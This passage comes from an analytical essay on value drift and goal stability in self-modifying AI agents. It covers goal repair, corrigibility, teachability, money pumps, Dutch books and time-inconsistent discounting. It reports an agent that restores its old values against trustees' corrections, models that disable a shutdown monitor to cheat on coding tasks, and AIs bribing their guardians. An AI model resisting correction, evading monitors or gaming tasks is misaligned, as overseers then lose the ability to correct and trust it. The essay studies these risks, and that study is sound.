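This limits the total drift. If the park agent's first change is 0.05 and c is 0.9, its changes total less than 0.05/(1 − 0.9), or 0.5. But the agent could still go from 0.8 almost to 0.3 while obeying the metagoal at every step. If c were 0.8 instead, the total would stay under 0.25, and the agent would keep choosing P. The metagoal compares each set of goals with the previous set, never with the original, so the total drift depends heavily on the size of the first change.

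Goertzel expects that in practice the changes will settle at a small, steady size rather than shrink to nothing, because random events will keep disturbing the agent's goals. He compares this to a damped oscillator that keeps receiving small kicks. These small changes can still add up to a large one, as they did for the agent that repaired itself only towards its last approved version.

The proposal relies on the contraction mapping theorem. If each step of a process brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor, repeating the process leads from every starting point to the same fixed point. Goertzel applies this to the probabilities of the agent's possible states, and argues informally that an agent with the metagoal would satisfy the condition on average. This is a large leap, because the metagoal compares one agent with its own past, whereas the theorem is about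 any two starting points. It's also unclear whether someone who wants to preserve goals should hope the argument succeeds, because if the theorem applied, an agent that started out wanting wildlife and one that started out wanting paperclips would end up with the same long-run pattern of goals.

Goertzel only sketches his proofs, and he lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the agent might put too little effort into the metagoal, or find ways around it over time. Rare but extreme events might outweigh the average case. The measure d might also miss something important, as it would if the park agent measured its concern for wildlife by birds alone and stopped caring about frogs.

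He also considers a looser metagoal, which he calls moderated goal evolution. It lets the agent's goals keep changing, but by no more than a set amount in a given time. This would suit someone who thinks values ought to develop, but it limits only the speed of change. At 0.01 a year, the park agent would reach plan Q in its twenty-seventh year.

### Goals that grow back

In *Goals That Grow Back*, published in July 2026, Goertzel extends the idea from changes an agent chooses to damage it suffers. He thinks this is an improvement partly because chosen changes and damage are hard to tell apart.

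Goertzel imagines deleting the sentence that states an AI system's goal. In most present systems, he says, nothing would bring it back. But a person's honesty is spread across many habits and memories. An honest person notices deceptions, finds evasion an effort and remembers the harm that past lies have done. If they lost the explicit goal of being honest, these habits and memories would probably restore something close to it. Goertzel says that a system possesses a goal when its ordinary thinking regenerates the goal in this way and the regenerated goal regains control of the system's behaviour.

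To make this precise, he describes a dial that reads zero when the goal is fully in place and rises as its supporting memories and connections go missing. Having the goal means that the system's normal operation keeps turning the dial down, and that damage turns it up only in proportion to the damage's extent. To measure how well a particular goal would survive, he suggests copying the system into a sandbox, deleting some of the goal's supporting memories and connections, and timing the recovery.

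Goertzel argues that an agent needs both a gate that checks the changes it chooses and what he calls a weave, the web of memories and connections from which a value can regrow. Without the weave, forgetting and tampering would wear the values away at a steady rate, even if the gate were perfect. The gate is needed because a single approved change could otherwise be large enough to destroy the values, however good the weave.

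His condition for bounded drift is that each round of repair reduces drift by more than the next round of changes and damage increases it. If this holds, total drift stays under a fixed ceiling, however many rounds there are. If it doesn't, the agent may lose its values completely after finitely many steps, each of which looks harmless.

Whether the gate should accept a change therefore depends on how far the agent has already drifted. Suppose the park agent is considering an upgrade that will lower w by 0.1. If its drift is 0.05, the upgrade takes it to 0.15, from which it can recover, so it should accept. If its drift is 0.18, the upgrade takes it to 0.28 and it switches to Q, so it should wait to allow more time for repair. If the agent in the earlier model repaired itself twice after each modification, its drift would level off at about 0.085 instead of 0.18. Or it could keep the ceiling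 at 0.18 and make modifications about twice as large. Goertzel concludes that an agent can be both stable and open to change if it schedules enough recovery time between big changes.

Goertzel had the mathematics but no experiments when he published this. He said that experiments would follow soon, and that testing a single value in one of his own agents would give a first measurement. Until then, nobody knows whether repair in a working system gets stronger as damage increases, as it does in the model with a ceiling, or reaches a limit. Goertzel points out that repair has to compete for resources with everything else an agent does, so an attacker could destroy a goal without attacking it directly, by depriving the repair process of resources. He would guarantee that process a minimum share.

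### When a correction looks like damage

A reader of Goertzel's essay objects that the dial measures only how far the system has moved from its established goal. It can't show whether the movement was damage or a revision that the system ought to keep. The gate has the same limitation, because it compares the size of a change with the system's capacity for repair, regardless of whether the change is right. A system that possesses a value deeply might therefore treat a correction as damage and restore the old value.

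Suppose a programmer's mistake gave the park agent a w of 0.5, and its memories and habits have formed around that number. The trustees discover the mistake and set w to 0.8. If each of the agent's repairs removes a tenth of the remaining distance from 0.5, w falls to 0.77 after one repair and to about 0.68 after five. After twenty repairs it is below 0.54 and the agent is choosing Q again. The agent scores very well on Goertzel's measure, even though its repairs have undone most of the trustees' correction.

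Goertzel wants goals to be changeable through deliberate, supervised revision. The trustees could presumably revise the agent's supporting memories along with the goal's weight, so that the new weight regrew instead of the old one. But someone would still have to decide which changes should be permanent, and the theory gives no criterion for this.

Another reader points out that an agent has many values, and repairing one may make others worse. With limited resources, the agent may never be able to restore them all to their starting point. The reader also asks why the starting point should have special status, since it is only one point on the agent's path.

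### Three places to keep the standard

Repair needs a standard to aim at, and the agent could leave this to its present self, a stored record or an outside party.

The agent's present self has the best access to what the agent now knows, and using it as the standard for repair requires no extra mechanism. But if that standard changes with the agent, each approved version becomes the new target, and drift reaches 0.9 after 50 modifications.

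A stored record does better because it gives repair a fixed target, but the record has to survive. If each modification has a 2% chance of corrupting it, a single copy has only about a 36% chance of lasting through 50 modifications. The agent can raise that chance to about 94% by keeping three copies, comparing them after each modification and restoring any that disagrees with the other two, provided that the copies fail independently and the comparison keeps working.

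More fundamentally, a perfectly preserved record, like the unchanged copy discussed earlier, may be wrong or out of date. Someone needs the authority to revise it, and if that is the agent, repair again relies partly on the agent's present self.

An outside party, such as the trustees, can remember the original standard and also change it for good reasons, so it can at least try to tell a correction from damage. But it may be slow or mistaken, and it may not see the drift until the agent's behaviour changes. Goertzel is sceptical of outside guardians, including other AI systems. He expects an advanced system to find ways round any fixed barrier, perhaps by bribing or negotiating with the people who could remove it, and he notes that the guardians need suitable motives themselves.

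The agent also has to let the outside party correct it. After a fault leaves its weight at 0.5, the park agent expects 65 points by its new values if it is left alone and 60.5 if the trustees restore the weight, so it would give up as much as 4.5 points to prevent the correction.

### A goal built to accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to remove this motive by turning an existing goal into a corrigible one. A corrigible agent has no incentive to avoid changes that people make through the proper channels.

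First, the designers give the agent a free choice, with each action it takes, of whether to accept updates or reject them. An agent that can simply say no has no reason to spend anything on locks or deception. Next, they change how it scores its actions. It scores each action by what the action would be worth, under the original goal, if the agent rejected all updates. It uses this score even when it accepts them. Finally, they add a small bonus, δ, for accepting. The new score is

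value of the action under the original goal, if it rejected updates + δ (if it accepts them)

The agent picks the action with the highest score at each step and gives no weight to later scores, so it has no reason to protect its future self.

Suppose the park agent, whose weight is now 0.5, knows that the trustees will restore that weight at the end of the year, and that it could lock them out by giving up 1 point.

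| Action | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Q, reject updates | 65 | 65 |
| Choose Q, accept updates | 60.5 | 65 + δ |
| Lock the trustees out and choose Q, reject updates | 64 | 64 |
| Lock the trustees out and choose Q, accept updates | 64 | 64 + δ |

Under the original goal, the agent rejects the update. If it couldn't reject it, it would lock the trustees out. Under the new goal, it pursues Q and accepts the correction. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't place value on the agent's goals themselves. If an action's results don't depend on which goal the agent has, the agent also performs as well on the original goal as before, until the first request for an update. An extension covers successors by penalising the agent for creating other agents that aren't corrigible, but it assumes that the designers know which actions would create them.

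Hudson tested the method in small simulated worlds and on three language models. The models had coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and were told they would be shut down if a monitor caught them planning to cheat. When they were also told they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time on average. That fell to 1% when they were told to pursue the transformed goal. They still tried to cheat about as often, which is expected because the transformation leaves the original goal in place. The experiment changed only the models' instructions, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model on such a goal.

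An agent of this kind can accept a correction without regretting the change or agreeing that anything was wrong, so correction works even after a fault has erased all its standards. The proof doesn't cover an agent that has its own standard for revising its goals, because such an agent cares about how they change. Corrigibility also makes the agent only as good as whoever controls the correction channel. Hudson notes that they could redirect the agent from goals that benefit everyone to their own private interests. The agent may also do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

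### Losing the capacity to be corrected

Even an agent that is willing to be corrected may become unable to learn from correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* argues that a self-modifying agent can keep performing well while it loses "teachability", the capacity to take in new corrections and generalise from them. This could happen without any hostility towards the people correcting it. An agent that simplifies its picture of the world to save effort might delete distinctions that it doesn't need for its task but would need to understand a later correction. It might reduce the influence of human feedback on its learning because feedback has tended to lower its score. It might also come to reject any edit that would make it easier to teach.

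The paper applies this to regret in the learning-theory sense, the shortfall from the best fixed choice. Proofs that certain learners keep this shortfall small assume that the learner's update method and the range of hypotheses it can consider stay fixed. An agent that edits either one may keep running its learning procedure without learning what it needs to.

In the earlier model, this would mean that each modification also weakens repair. Suppose it reduces the strength of the next repair by a twentieth, so that the first repair removes 10% of the drift, the second 9.5%, and so on. Drift is then no longer capped at 0.18, and the agent switches to Q at the twenty-third modification.

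The paper's own evidence is slight. In a small artificial classification task, one learner stopped training at a set limit and another continued well past it, with almost the same accuracy (91.7% and 91.5%). The same set of corrections then improved the first learner by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0044. That difference is much smaller than the reported spread in either figure, and neither learner edited its own program. The paper presents the study as a toy illustration.

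The proposed remedy adds a second test for every self-modification, so that the agent may adopt a change only if it keeps performing well and also remains teachable. People could check teachability by giving the agent a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much it changes in response. This is nearly the opposite of Goertzel's sandbox test, which measures how strongly a system returns to its goal after a disturbance. An agent that reversed every change would pass his test but fail this one. The park agent should restore w after a software fault lowers it but accept a change made by the trustees, even one of the same size. To do that, it needs reliable information about where each change came from.

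If the agent could edit this second test, it could weaken the test whenever a useful change would otherwise fail it. The paper therefore recommends keeping the test where the agent can't rewrite it, for example in separate hardware or with people who must approve each change.

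## Whether inconsistent values over time are a mistake

Most methods of repair depend on knowing which values to restore. But an agent that wants one thing this year and the opposite next year looks irrational whatever the right values are. If such inconsistency is a mistake in itself, we can call some changes of values errors without first settling which values are right.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

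The case for calling an agent's preferences irrational is clearest when they contradict each other at a single moment. Suppose the park agent has a third plan, R, and prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. No set of scores can produce these preferences, because P would have to score higher than itself. The agent also has no best plan, since whichever it picks, it would rather have one of the others.

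An agent may instead change its values once without having learned anything. For example, a fault lowers w from 0.8 to 0.5, and w stays there. The agent has one consistent ranking of its plans before the fault and another after it. The two rankings conflict, but the agent never holds both at once. The same is true of coherent drift, in which values move slowly in one direction and the agent's preferences are consistent at every stage.

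The agent's values may also go back and forth, with w falling to 0.5, returning to 0.8 and falling again. This is a form of incoherent drift, meaning value drift that reverses, cycles or depends on circumstances the agent considers irrelevant. An agent's choices can reverse without its values changing. An agent that favours wildlife in the breeding season and visitors in August may have one fixed set of values that takes account of the date. People who fail to save for retirement and then regret it may not have changed their values either. As *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) recounts, economists have explained such cases by fixed preferences and a way of discounting the future that makes choices inconsistent over time.

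### What a dealer could take

The usual argument that inconsistency is irrational relies on a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it with a sure loss. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple, which leaves it with an apple again but three pennies poorer.

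An agent whose values go back and forth can lose in the same way. Suppose the park agent needs a permanent permit for whichever plan it follows, and a dealer will swap one permit for the other in exchange for 1 point. All the trades take place in one winter, before either plan begins. The agent starts with w at 0.8 and a permit for P. When w falls to 0.5, Q is worth 65 points over its whole future and P only 60, so the agent gives up 1 point to swap. When w returns to 0.8, P is worth 84 and Q only 50, so it gives up another point to swap back. It now has its original permit and 2 fewer points, and ten such cycles would lose it 20 points.

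If w falls once and stays at 0.5, the agent pays once, and the dealer has nothing more to offer it. The agent has gained 4 points by its new values but lost 35 by its original ones, 34 of them from following Q. The cycling agent would need eighteen cycles to lose more than that. The money pump argument leaves out this loss because the agent at 0.5 thinks it made a good trade, and the argument covers only losses that every stage of the agent would recognise.

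A dealer who knows that w is about to fall can do slightly better. If the agent at 0.8 holds the permit for Q, he can sell it P before the fall and Q again afterwards. After a single change in w, the agent has the permit it started with and 2 points fewer, which is a loss by the values of both stages. The dealer can't repeat this unless w goes back up.

The agent can protect itself if it knows how w will change. If w is 0.5 but due to return to 0.8 before spring, the agent has no reason to pay for a permit it will never use. The loss is also less clear if the agent gets some use out of each permit, for example by following Q for a year while it prefers Q. Bales shows that we can describe the fruit trader as consistent by supposing that it values a banana above an apple at the first time, a carrot above a banana at the second, and an apple above a carrot at the third. Since any behaviour fits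 some utility function, a series of trades is evidence of inconsistency only if we have independent reason to think that the agent doesn't care about the date.

### The same argument about beliefs

Philosophers have studied this kind of argument in most detail for beliefs, with bets in place of trades. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable but that together guarantee it a loss. David Lewis proved that an agent is open to a Dutch book over time if it updates its beliefs by any rule other than conditionalization. Under conditionalization, when an agent learns something, its new probability for any claim equals the probability it already gave that claim on the supposition that it would learn that thing. Paul Teller made the proof known in 1973 and credited Lewis, according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016).

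Suppose the park agent thinks a wet spring and a dry one are equally likely, and that the marsh has a 50% chance of flooding if the spring is wet. But whenever the spring is wet, the agent becomes 80% sure of a flood, even if it has learned nothing else. A bookmaker who knows this can offer the agent three bets, each fair by its probabilities at the time.

1. Before the spring, the agent sells him a ticket for 50 points that pays 100 if the marsh floods. They cancel the sale if the spring is dry.
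2. Also before the spring, they each stake 15 points on the weather, and the agent backs a wet spring.
3. If the spring is wet, the agent buys a ticket from him for 80 points that pays 100 if the marsh floods.

| What happens | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet spring, flood | −50 | +15 | +20 | −15 |
| Wet spring, no flood | +50 | +15 | −80 | −15 |
| Dry spring | 0 | −15 | no bet | −15 |

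Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives the general formula. For each point a ticket pays, the sure loss is

d × (r − n)

where d is the probability of the evidence, n is the probability that the agent gave the claim on the supposition of that evidence, and r is the probability it actually moves to. Here that is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) × 100, or 15 points. If r is lower than n, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet. The proof assumes that the agent never mistakes its evidence. Some philosophers object that the agent would see the loss coming and refuse the first two bets, though Briggs thinks Brian Skyrms has answered them.

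Bas van Fraassen used similar bets to defend a principle he called Reflection:

present probability of A, given that your later probability of A will be r = r

An agent that obeys Reflection treats its later self as an expert. If it is certain that tomorrow it will be 80% sure of a flood, it should be 80% sure of that flood today. An agent that violates Reflection can again suffer a sure loss of d × (r − n), where d is now the probability that its later self will have the opinion r.

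But following Reflection is sometimes a mistake. Briggs discusses a counterexample from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you think there is an even chance that someone will slip you the drug, and only a 1% chance that you can fly, drugged or not. With tickets that pay 100 points, a bookmaker can take 0.5 × (0.99 − 0.01) × 100, or 49 points, from you. But you would be foolish to avoid this loss by believing that, if someone drugs you, you will probably be able to fly.

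### Two people, or one person at two times

Christensen concluded in 1991 that an agent can be open to a Dutch book over time without being irrational. Suppose one ranger is 50% sure that the marsh will flood and another is 80% sure. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from the first for 50 points that pays 100 if the marsh floods, then sell it to the second for 80. Together the rangers are certain to lose 30 points, but this doesn't show that either is irrational. In Christensen's view, a person who believes something today and its opposite tomorrow is in the same position as two people who disagree.

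The comparison works for values too. If two managers with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 took turns running the park from a shared budget, the dealer in permits could take 2 points from them in each round. They would have good reason to agree on a policy, but neither would have to conclude that their own values were confused. Christensen (1996) also discusses a more basic complaint about Dutch books, that no bookmaker both knows our exact degrees of belief and can force us to bet.

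Briggs rejects the comparison with two people. We use our beliefs to draw inferences and make plans, and we couldn't do either if our earlier and later selves agreed no more than strangers do. We can still change our minds, but we shouldn't adopt a policy of changing our beliefs in ways that make no sense by our current standards.

Briggs seems right about the agent and the wet spring. The agent had already judged how strongly a wet spring would indicate a flood, then ignored that judgement when the wet spring came, whereas the two rangers had no shared judgement to ignore. But this answer depends on a connection between the agent's earlier and later beliefs beyond their belonging to the same agent.

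### Incoherence and self-doubt

If the bets reveal a fault in the wet spring case, it is puzzling that they reveal none in the drug case. As *Diachronic Dutch Books* presents the problem, if an argument gives the wrong result about Reflection, we may have reason to distrust Lewis's argument as well.

Briggs replies that some Dutch books show incoherence and others only self-doubt. If you believe both that the marsh will flood and that it won't, you are incoherent, because they can't both be true. If you believe that you hold two contradictory beliefs, you are only doubting yourself, and you may be right.

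To distinguish incoherence from self-doubt, Briggs holds an agent's actual bets fixed and considers how they would turn out in other circumstances, including some in which the agent has different beliefs. The bets reveal incoherence only if they lose in all of these circumstances. Suppose nobody gives you LSQ, and you have made the first two bets but not the third and lost 49 points. If someone had given you LSQ, the same two bets would have won you 50 points, assuming you still couldn't fly, so they reveal only self-doubt.

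The case of the wet spring has a different result because Briggs, following Lewis, considers only circumstances in which whatever the agent learned is true. If the agent learned that the spring was wet, it has made all three bets and loses 15 points whether or not the marsh floods. If it learned that the spring was dry, it has already lost 15 points on the weather. The agent loses in every circumstance Briggs considers, so its habit is incoherent.

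Briggs also proposes a replacement for Reflection, which subtracts from your later opinion, r, the amount D by which you expect r to overstate what your evidence will support. In one example, you are 90% sure that an eloquent magician knows how a coin landed, and you know that he will convince you completely of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows it and a 5% chance that he guessed correctly, so D is 0.05. Supposing that he will convince you of heads, you should therefore be 95% confident in heads. In the LSQ case, the correction removes the drug's whole effect.

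If the park agent's w is an estimate of what the trustees want, then w is a belief and all of this applies to it. If w is a final value, the argument is missing an important part, because the agent's earlier probabilities determine what it should believe after a wet spring, but a weight of 0.8 doesn't determine what the weight should be next year. An agent whose weight falls to 0.5 therefore need not break any rule it accepted beforehand, unless it has a standard of revision, such as the trustees' rule.

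Self-doubt carries over more easily. An agent that expects its weight to fall to 0.5 but still chooses by 0.8 is like a person who expects to believe they can fly after taking LSQ but doesn't believe it now. The dealer can profit by selling the agent P before the fall and Q afterwards. But the agent isn't contradicting itself. It doesn't regard its later self as an expert on wildlife, and Harman's objections to deferring to one's later preferences support that view. However, the agent can't calculate a correction like D unless some standard for w plays the part of the evidence.

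An agent can also follow a policy that makes no sense by any of its values. Suppose it knows that w will go back and forth all winter and that it will pay the dealer each time. It could prevent this without giving anything up, but it doesn't. It will end the winter with the same permit and fewer points. The agent ranks this outcome below keeping the permit and the points at both stages, so the policy is a mistake whichever weight is right.

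### Whether rationality applies over time

Some philosophers think even this mistake must belong to a particular moment. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden argues that rationality doesn't require a person's attitudes at different times to fit together in any particular way. *Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls a requirement synchronic if it concerns how things ought to be at one time, and diachronic if it concerns how they ought to be across time. Hedden thinks all the fundamental requirements are synchronic. Podgorski (2016), who defends diachronic requirements, quotes Hedden's claim that, for judging rationality, the relationship between stages of one person isn't importantly different from that between stages of different people.

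In *Time-slice rationality*, Hedden proposes replacing conditionalization with a rule about what to believe given the evidence you have now. He would replace Reflection with a rule to defer to anyone you take to be an expert, which may or may not include your later self.

On this view, neither a one-way change nor a cycle is a fault in itself. But Hedden also holds that a given body of evidence makes only one set of ultimate preferences rational. If the park agent has the same evidence when its weight is 0.8 as when it is 0.5, at least one of the two stages is irrational, and that stage would be irrational even if the other had never existed. Someone who accepts Hedden's view of time but thinks that reason permits either weight would not have this objection.

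The philosopher Michael Bratman gives reasons for wanting more stability than Hedden requires. People have limited time to deliberate, and they have to coordinate their actions now with their later actions and with other people's. Plans help only if people don't reconsider them at every opportunity. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of a student who wants a degree and has to choose a subject, then stick with it long enough to finish the courses. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes at least one diachronic requirement, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans.

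Suppose the park agent can build a wetland or a visitor centre, each taking two consecutive years, and its weight changes every year. When the weight is 0.8, it starts the wetland. The next year the weight is 0.5, so it abandons the wetland and starts the visitor centre, which it abandons a year later. It never finishes either project, although at both weights it would prefer either finished project to two abandoned building sites.

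Hedden can say that each stage made its own mistake by starting a project it should have expected its successor to abandon. This is a good reply if the agent could have predicted the changes. If it couldn't, each stage may have reasoned perfectly well, and the agent has still wasted every year. Hedden allows that extended processes such as reasoning may be subject to requirements, provided these derive from more fundamental synchronic ones. It may not matter much whether we call the agent irrational or only badly built, because either way every stage has a reason to want the pattern to stop once the agent discovers it.

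Bratman's reasons count much less against a one-way change. An agent that abandons the wetland once and then finishes the visitor centre has wasted a single year, and its later plans can be as stable as anyone's.

### When improvements cannot lead in a circle

An agent's values sometimes change in response to what it has received. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), the economist von Weizsäcker imagines a person whose life keeps improving, judged by their tastes at each moment, until they are back where they started. Economists measure progress by how well people's preferences are satisfied, and this measure would be of little use if such circles were possible. He therefore looks for conditions that rule them out.

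His main condition is that preferences be adaptive. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) defines this to mean that someone who is accustomed to x but prefers y will still prefer y to x once they are accustomed to y. For example, a person who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences also satisfy the definition.

People with "anti-adaptive" preferences come to think more highly of what they have left behind. The park agent would have such preferences if a year of P lowered w to 0.5 and a year of Q raised it to 0.8. It would then change plans every year and consider each change an improvement.

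Suppose we can compare scores between different tastes, and a person always gives a situation its highest score when they are used to it. Then we can prove that a series of improvements never leads them back to where they started. Each improvement raises the score according to their tastes at the time, and getting used to the new situation either raises it further or leaves it the same, so they always end up with a higher score than they had at the start.

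If we can't compare scores in this way, adaptive preferences may not be enough. A counterexample from von Weizsäcker has three situations.

| Situation the person is used to | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

The person willingly moves from A to B, then to C, then back to A. These preferences are adaptive, since the person never prefers the situation they have just left.

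To rule out cases like this, he assumes that people choose among combinations of goods whose amounts can vary continuously. He then adds the following conditions.

- Small changes in goods or tastes don't reverse a strict preference.
- More of the goods is always better.
- When there are two goods, take any combination and draw a curve through all the others that a person with certain tastes likes equally well. For two different sets of tastes, these curves must either be identical or meet only at that combination.
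- When there are more than two goods, the same holds for any two-dimensional selection of combinations. Also, if a person can improve from x to y and then from y to z, they can replace y with some mixture of x and z.

If tastes depend only on what the person consumed in the previous period, these conditions ensure that adaptive preferences never lead in a circle.

He also proves a result in the other direction. It keeps the first two conditions and adds that, at given prices and with a given budget, a person's purchases eventually settle at the same point whatever tastes they began with. If improvements then never lead in a circle, the person's preferences are adaptive. There is also a fixed scoring function V such that

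V(y) > V(x) exactly when a series of improvements leads from x to y

This gives economists a stable measure of progress even though people's tastes change. The theorems apply to tastes that depend on past consumption, so we can't use them to determine whether a series of software faults could lead the park agent in a circle.

In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Vanberg questions whether V measures what is good for a person. Someone might willingly go from x to y and then from y to z, even though they preferred x to z at the outset. Drinking and smoking seem to produce adaptive preferences, but it is less plausible that people would choose to acquire those habits. Vanberg worries that an economist who trusted V could justify forcing someone straight from x to z for their own good.

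Gandhi's pills illustrate the same problem. Each pill is an improvement by the values he has when he takes it, and the series never leads back to the start, but it ends with him willing to murder. The absence of a cycle is therefore no evidence that a change is harmless.

### Whether AI systems would avoid exploitation

Bales rejects a version, inspired by Omohundro and Yudkowsky, of the argument that we might expect advanced AI systems to be free of these inconsistencies, whether or not the inconsistencies are irrational. The argument is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and a system that others can exploit seems less competent.

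He points out that some successful institutions are exploitable. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, its preferences form a cycle even though each member's are consistent. A democracy's preferences may also form a cycle over time, if one government prefers X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Companies and democracies face serious competition but keep these methods, presumably because the harm is small or the methods have other advantages.

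Intelligence may even make consistency harder. People violate the usual rules of consistent choice in ways that many animals don't, perhaps because more intelligent agents have more complicated preferences, which can conflict in more ways.

A money pump is a danger only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer the trades, or if ordinary events happen to offer the trades in the wrong order. Others can still exploit a consistent agent by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more than it does. Developers may therefore do better to teach a system about financial markets than to remove every inconsistency. Removing them all may also take more computation than any system can perform.

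An inconsistent AI may not want to build a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor that preferred A to C would be willing to pay to get A instead of C, even though the original AI considers A worse.

Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation will probably make AI systems more consistent, especially in situations they meet often or where somebody is likely to exploit them. This weaker conclusion is plausible, but the pressure may not affect all value drift equally. An agent whose values keep reversing can lose money repeatedly, so its developers or competitors may well find the fault. A dealer can extract at most two payments from a one-way change, so the pressure Bales describes could remove cycles and leave one-way drift almost untouched.

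### Which changes produce regret

After a full cycle, the park agent's w is back at 0.8, and it can see that choosing Q during its year at 0.5 lost it 3.4 points. It can therefore regret the fall out of its ordinary concern for wildlife and visitors, without any standard of revision. If w falls to 0.5 again, the agent will object that the return to 0.8 led it to choose P, which lost it 0.5 points a year. In a cycle, some stage always has grounds to object to another, provided the agent can remember the change and each stage cares about what happens while the other is in charge. An agent like Ronya, who counts failures only by the values she has at the time, would have no objection.

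If w falls once and stays at 0.5, the agent never returns to the values by which the fall was a loss. It may therefore never regret the change, even though the loss, measured by its original values, may be much larger than any loss a cycling agent incurs. Regret is thus a much better sign of reversals than of one-way drift.

Inconsistency over time doesn't show which of an agent's values are right. If there is one correct weight to give wildlife, an agent that has held both 0.8 and 0.5 was wrong at least once, however many times it switched between them.

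A self-modifying agent that discovers its cycle can stop it by fixing w. It might choose a compromise value, as Pettigrew's averaging suggests. But at each stage the agent would prefer to fix w at its current value, so the result may depend on when it discovers the cycle. If it does so when w is 0.5 and fixes w there, it will stop losing points to the dealer, but it will also never return to the values that would make it regret the fall in w.

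## Which faults incoherent drift could point to

An agent that finds its values reversing has a reason to stop the pattern, but it needs to know the cause to repair itself. There are at least seven possible causes. Some affect only how the agent plans, without changing its values, and in one case there was never a correct value to go back to.

### Rewards that look better as they come near

Suppose the park agent is building a hide for birdwatchers. It can open the hide half finished on day 5, which is worth 10 points, or finish the work and open on day 7, which is worth 15. It values a future reward at

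amount / (1 + delay in days)

On day 0 the agent prefers to finish the hide, because finishing is worth 15/8, or 1.875, and opening early is worth 10/6, or about 1.67. On day 2 the options tie at 2.5. On day 5 opening the half-finished hide is worth 10 immediately and finishing it is worth 15/3, or 5, so the agent opens early. It has learned nothing since day 0, and it cares about birds and visitors as much as it did then.

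Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced such reversals to discounting that depends on how far away a reward is. Caring about particular dates doesn't cause them. Someone who looks forward to champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday gives that day the same importance whenever they think about it. But if a reward's weight depends on its distance, people will keep to their plans only if each extra day of delay reduces its value by the same proportion. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extend this result to agents that discount differently as they age. Such an agent never revises its plans, whatever its environment, if and only if at every age its weights for the remaining times are proportional to the weights it started with.

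Discounting by distance makes the agent switch to the nearer reward on a predictable date, here just after day 2. But a fault that made the agent less patient between day 0 and day 5 could produce the same two choices. To tell the two explanations apart, we can ask one more question on day 0.

| Cause | Day 0: 10 now or 15 in two days? | Day 0: 10 on day 5 or 15 on day 7? | Day 5: 10 now or 15 in two days? |
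|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting by distance | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| A change in the agent | 15 | 15 | 10 |

If discounting is the cause, the agent is already impatient on day 0 about anything it can have immediately. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) designed experiments to separate discounting from other causes in people. About half of those who chose inconsistently over time had the same preference whether the two rewards were near or far, so discounting by distance can't explain their reversals.

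Other evidence for this kind of discounting is easy to misread. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both became shorter. This switch is like the difference between the first two columns of the table. *Time consistency and stationarity* points out that someone's preferences can change with the delay in this way even if they never disagree with their future self about what should happen on a given day.

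Strotz describes two remedies that lead to opposite choices. One is to commit in advance. On day 0 the park agent would give up as much as 0.21 points, by its valuation that day, for a lock that keeps the hide shut until day 7. The other is to accept that it will open the hide early and choose the best plan among those it will follow. Strotz saw nothing "patently irrational" in such a conflict with oneself, as long as one takes it into account. A self-modifying agent could also change itself to discount at a constant rate, as Strotz thought parents and society sometimes get children to do.

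### Planning a fixed number of steps ahead

An agent may also change its plans because new options keep coming within the range of time it considers. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a reward once or keep waiting. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent counts only what it will receive at the current step and the next. At step 1 it decides to wait and collect 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it also counts the 3/4 available at step 3, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every later step, so it never collects anything.

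If this agent can modify itself, it has a further problem. At step 1 it cares about steps 1 and 2, but it can foresee that its next self will care about steps 2 and 3 and, by its present standards, will give up a real reward for a worthless one. This looks just like value drift, so the agent has a reason to prevent it, for example by making its next self care only about step 2, which would secure the 2/3. But by the same reasoning, an agent that planned ten years ahead would want a successor that planned nine years ahead, then one that planned eight, until it cared about nothing at all, so its attempt at repair would make the fault permanent.

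To distinguish this fault from discounting by distance, we can move a large reward further away one step at a time. An agent that discounts will lose interest gradually, while an agent with a fixed horizon will ignore the reward completely once it is beyond that horizon. We can also change how far ahead the agent plans and see whether its reversals move.

Planning further ahead doesn't help in the example, because the last step the agent considers always offers a better reward. Discounting future rewards at a constant rate does help. If each step of delay takes a tenth off a reward's value, then at step 3 the agent compares 3/4 now with 0.9 × 4/5, or 0.72, for waiting, and collects, even though it still looks only one step ahead. Caring about everything up to a fixed date would also keep the agent's plans consistent, but its designers would have to know when its life would end. Lattimore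 and Hutter note that many game-playing programs plan to a fixed depth and rarely have serious problems, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

### Random error in copying and editing

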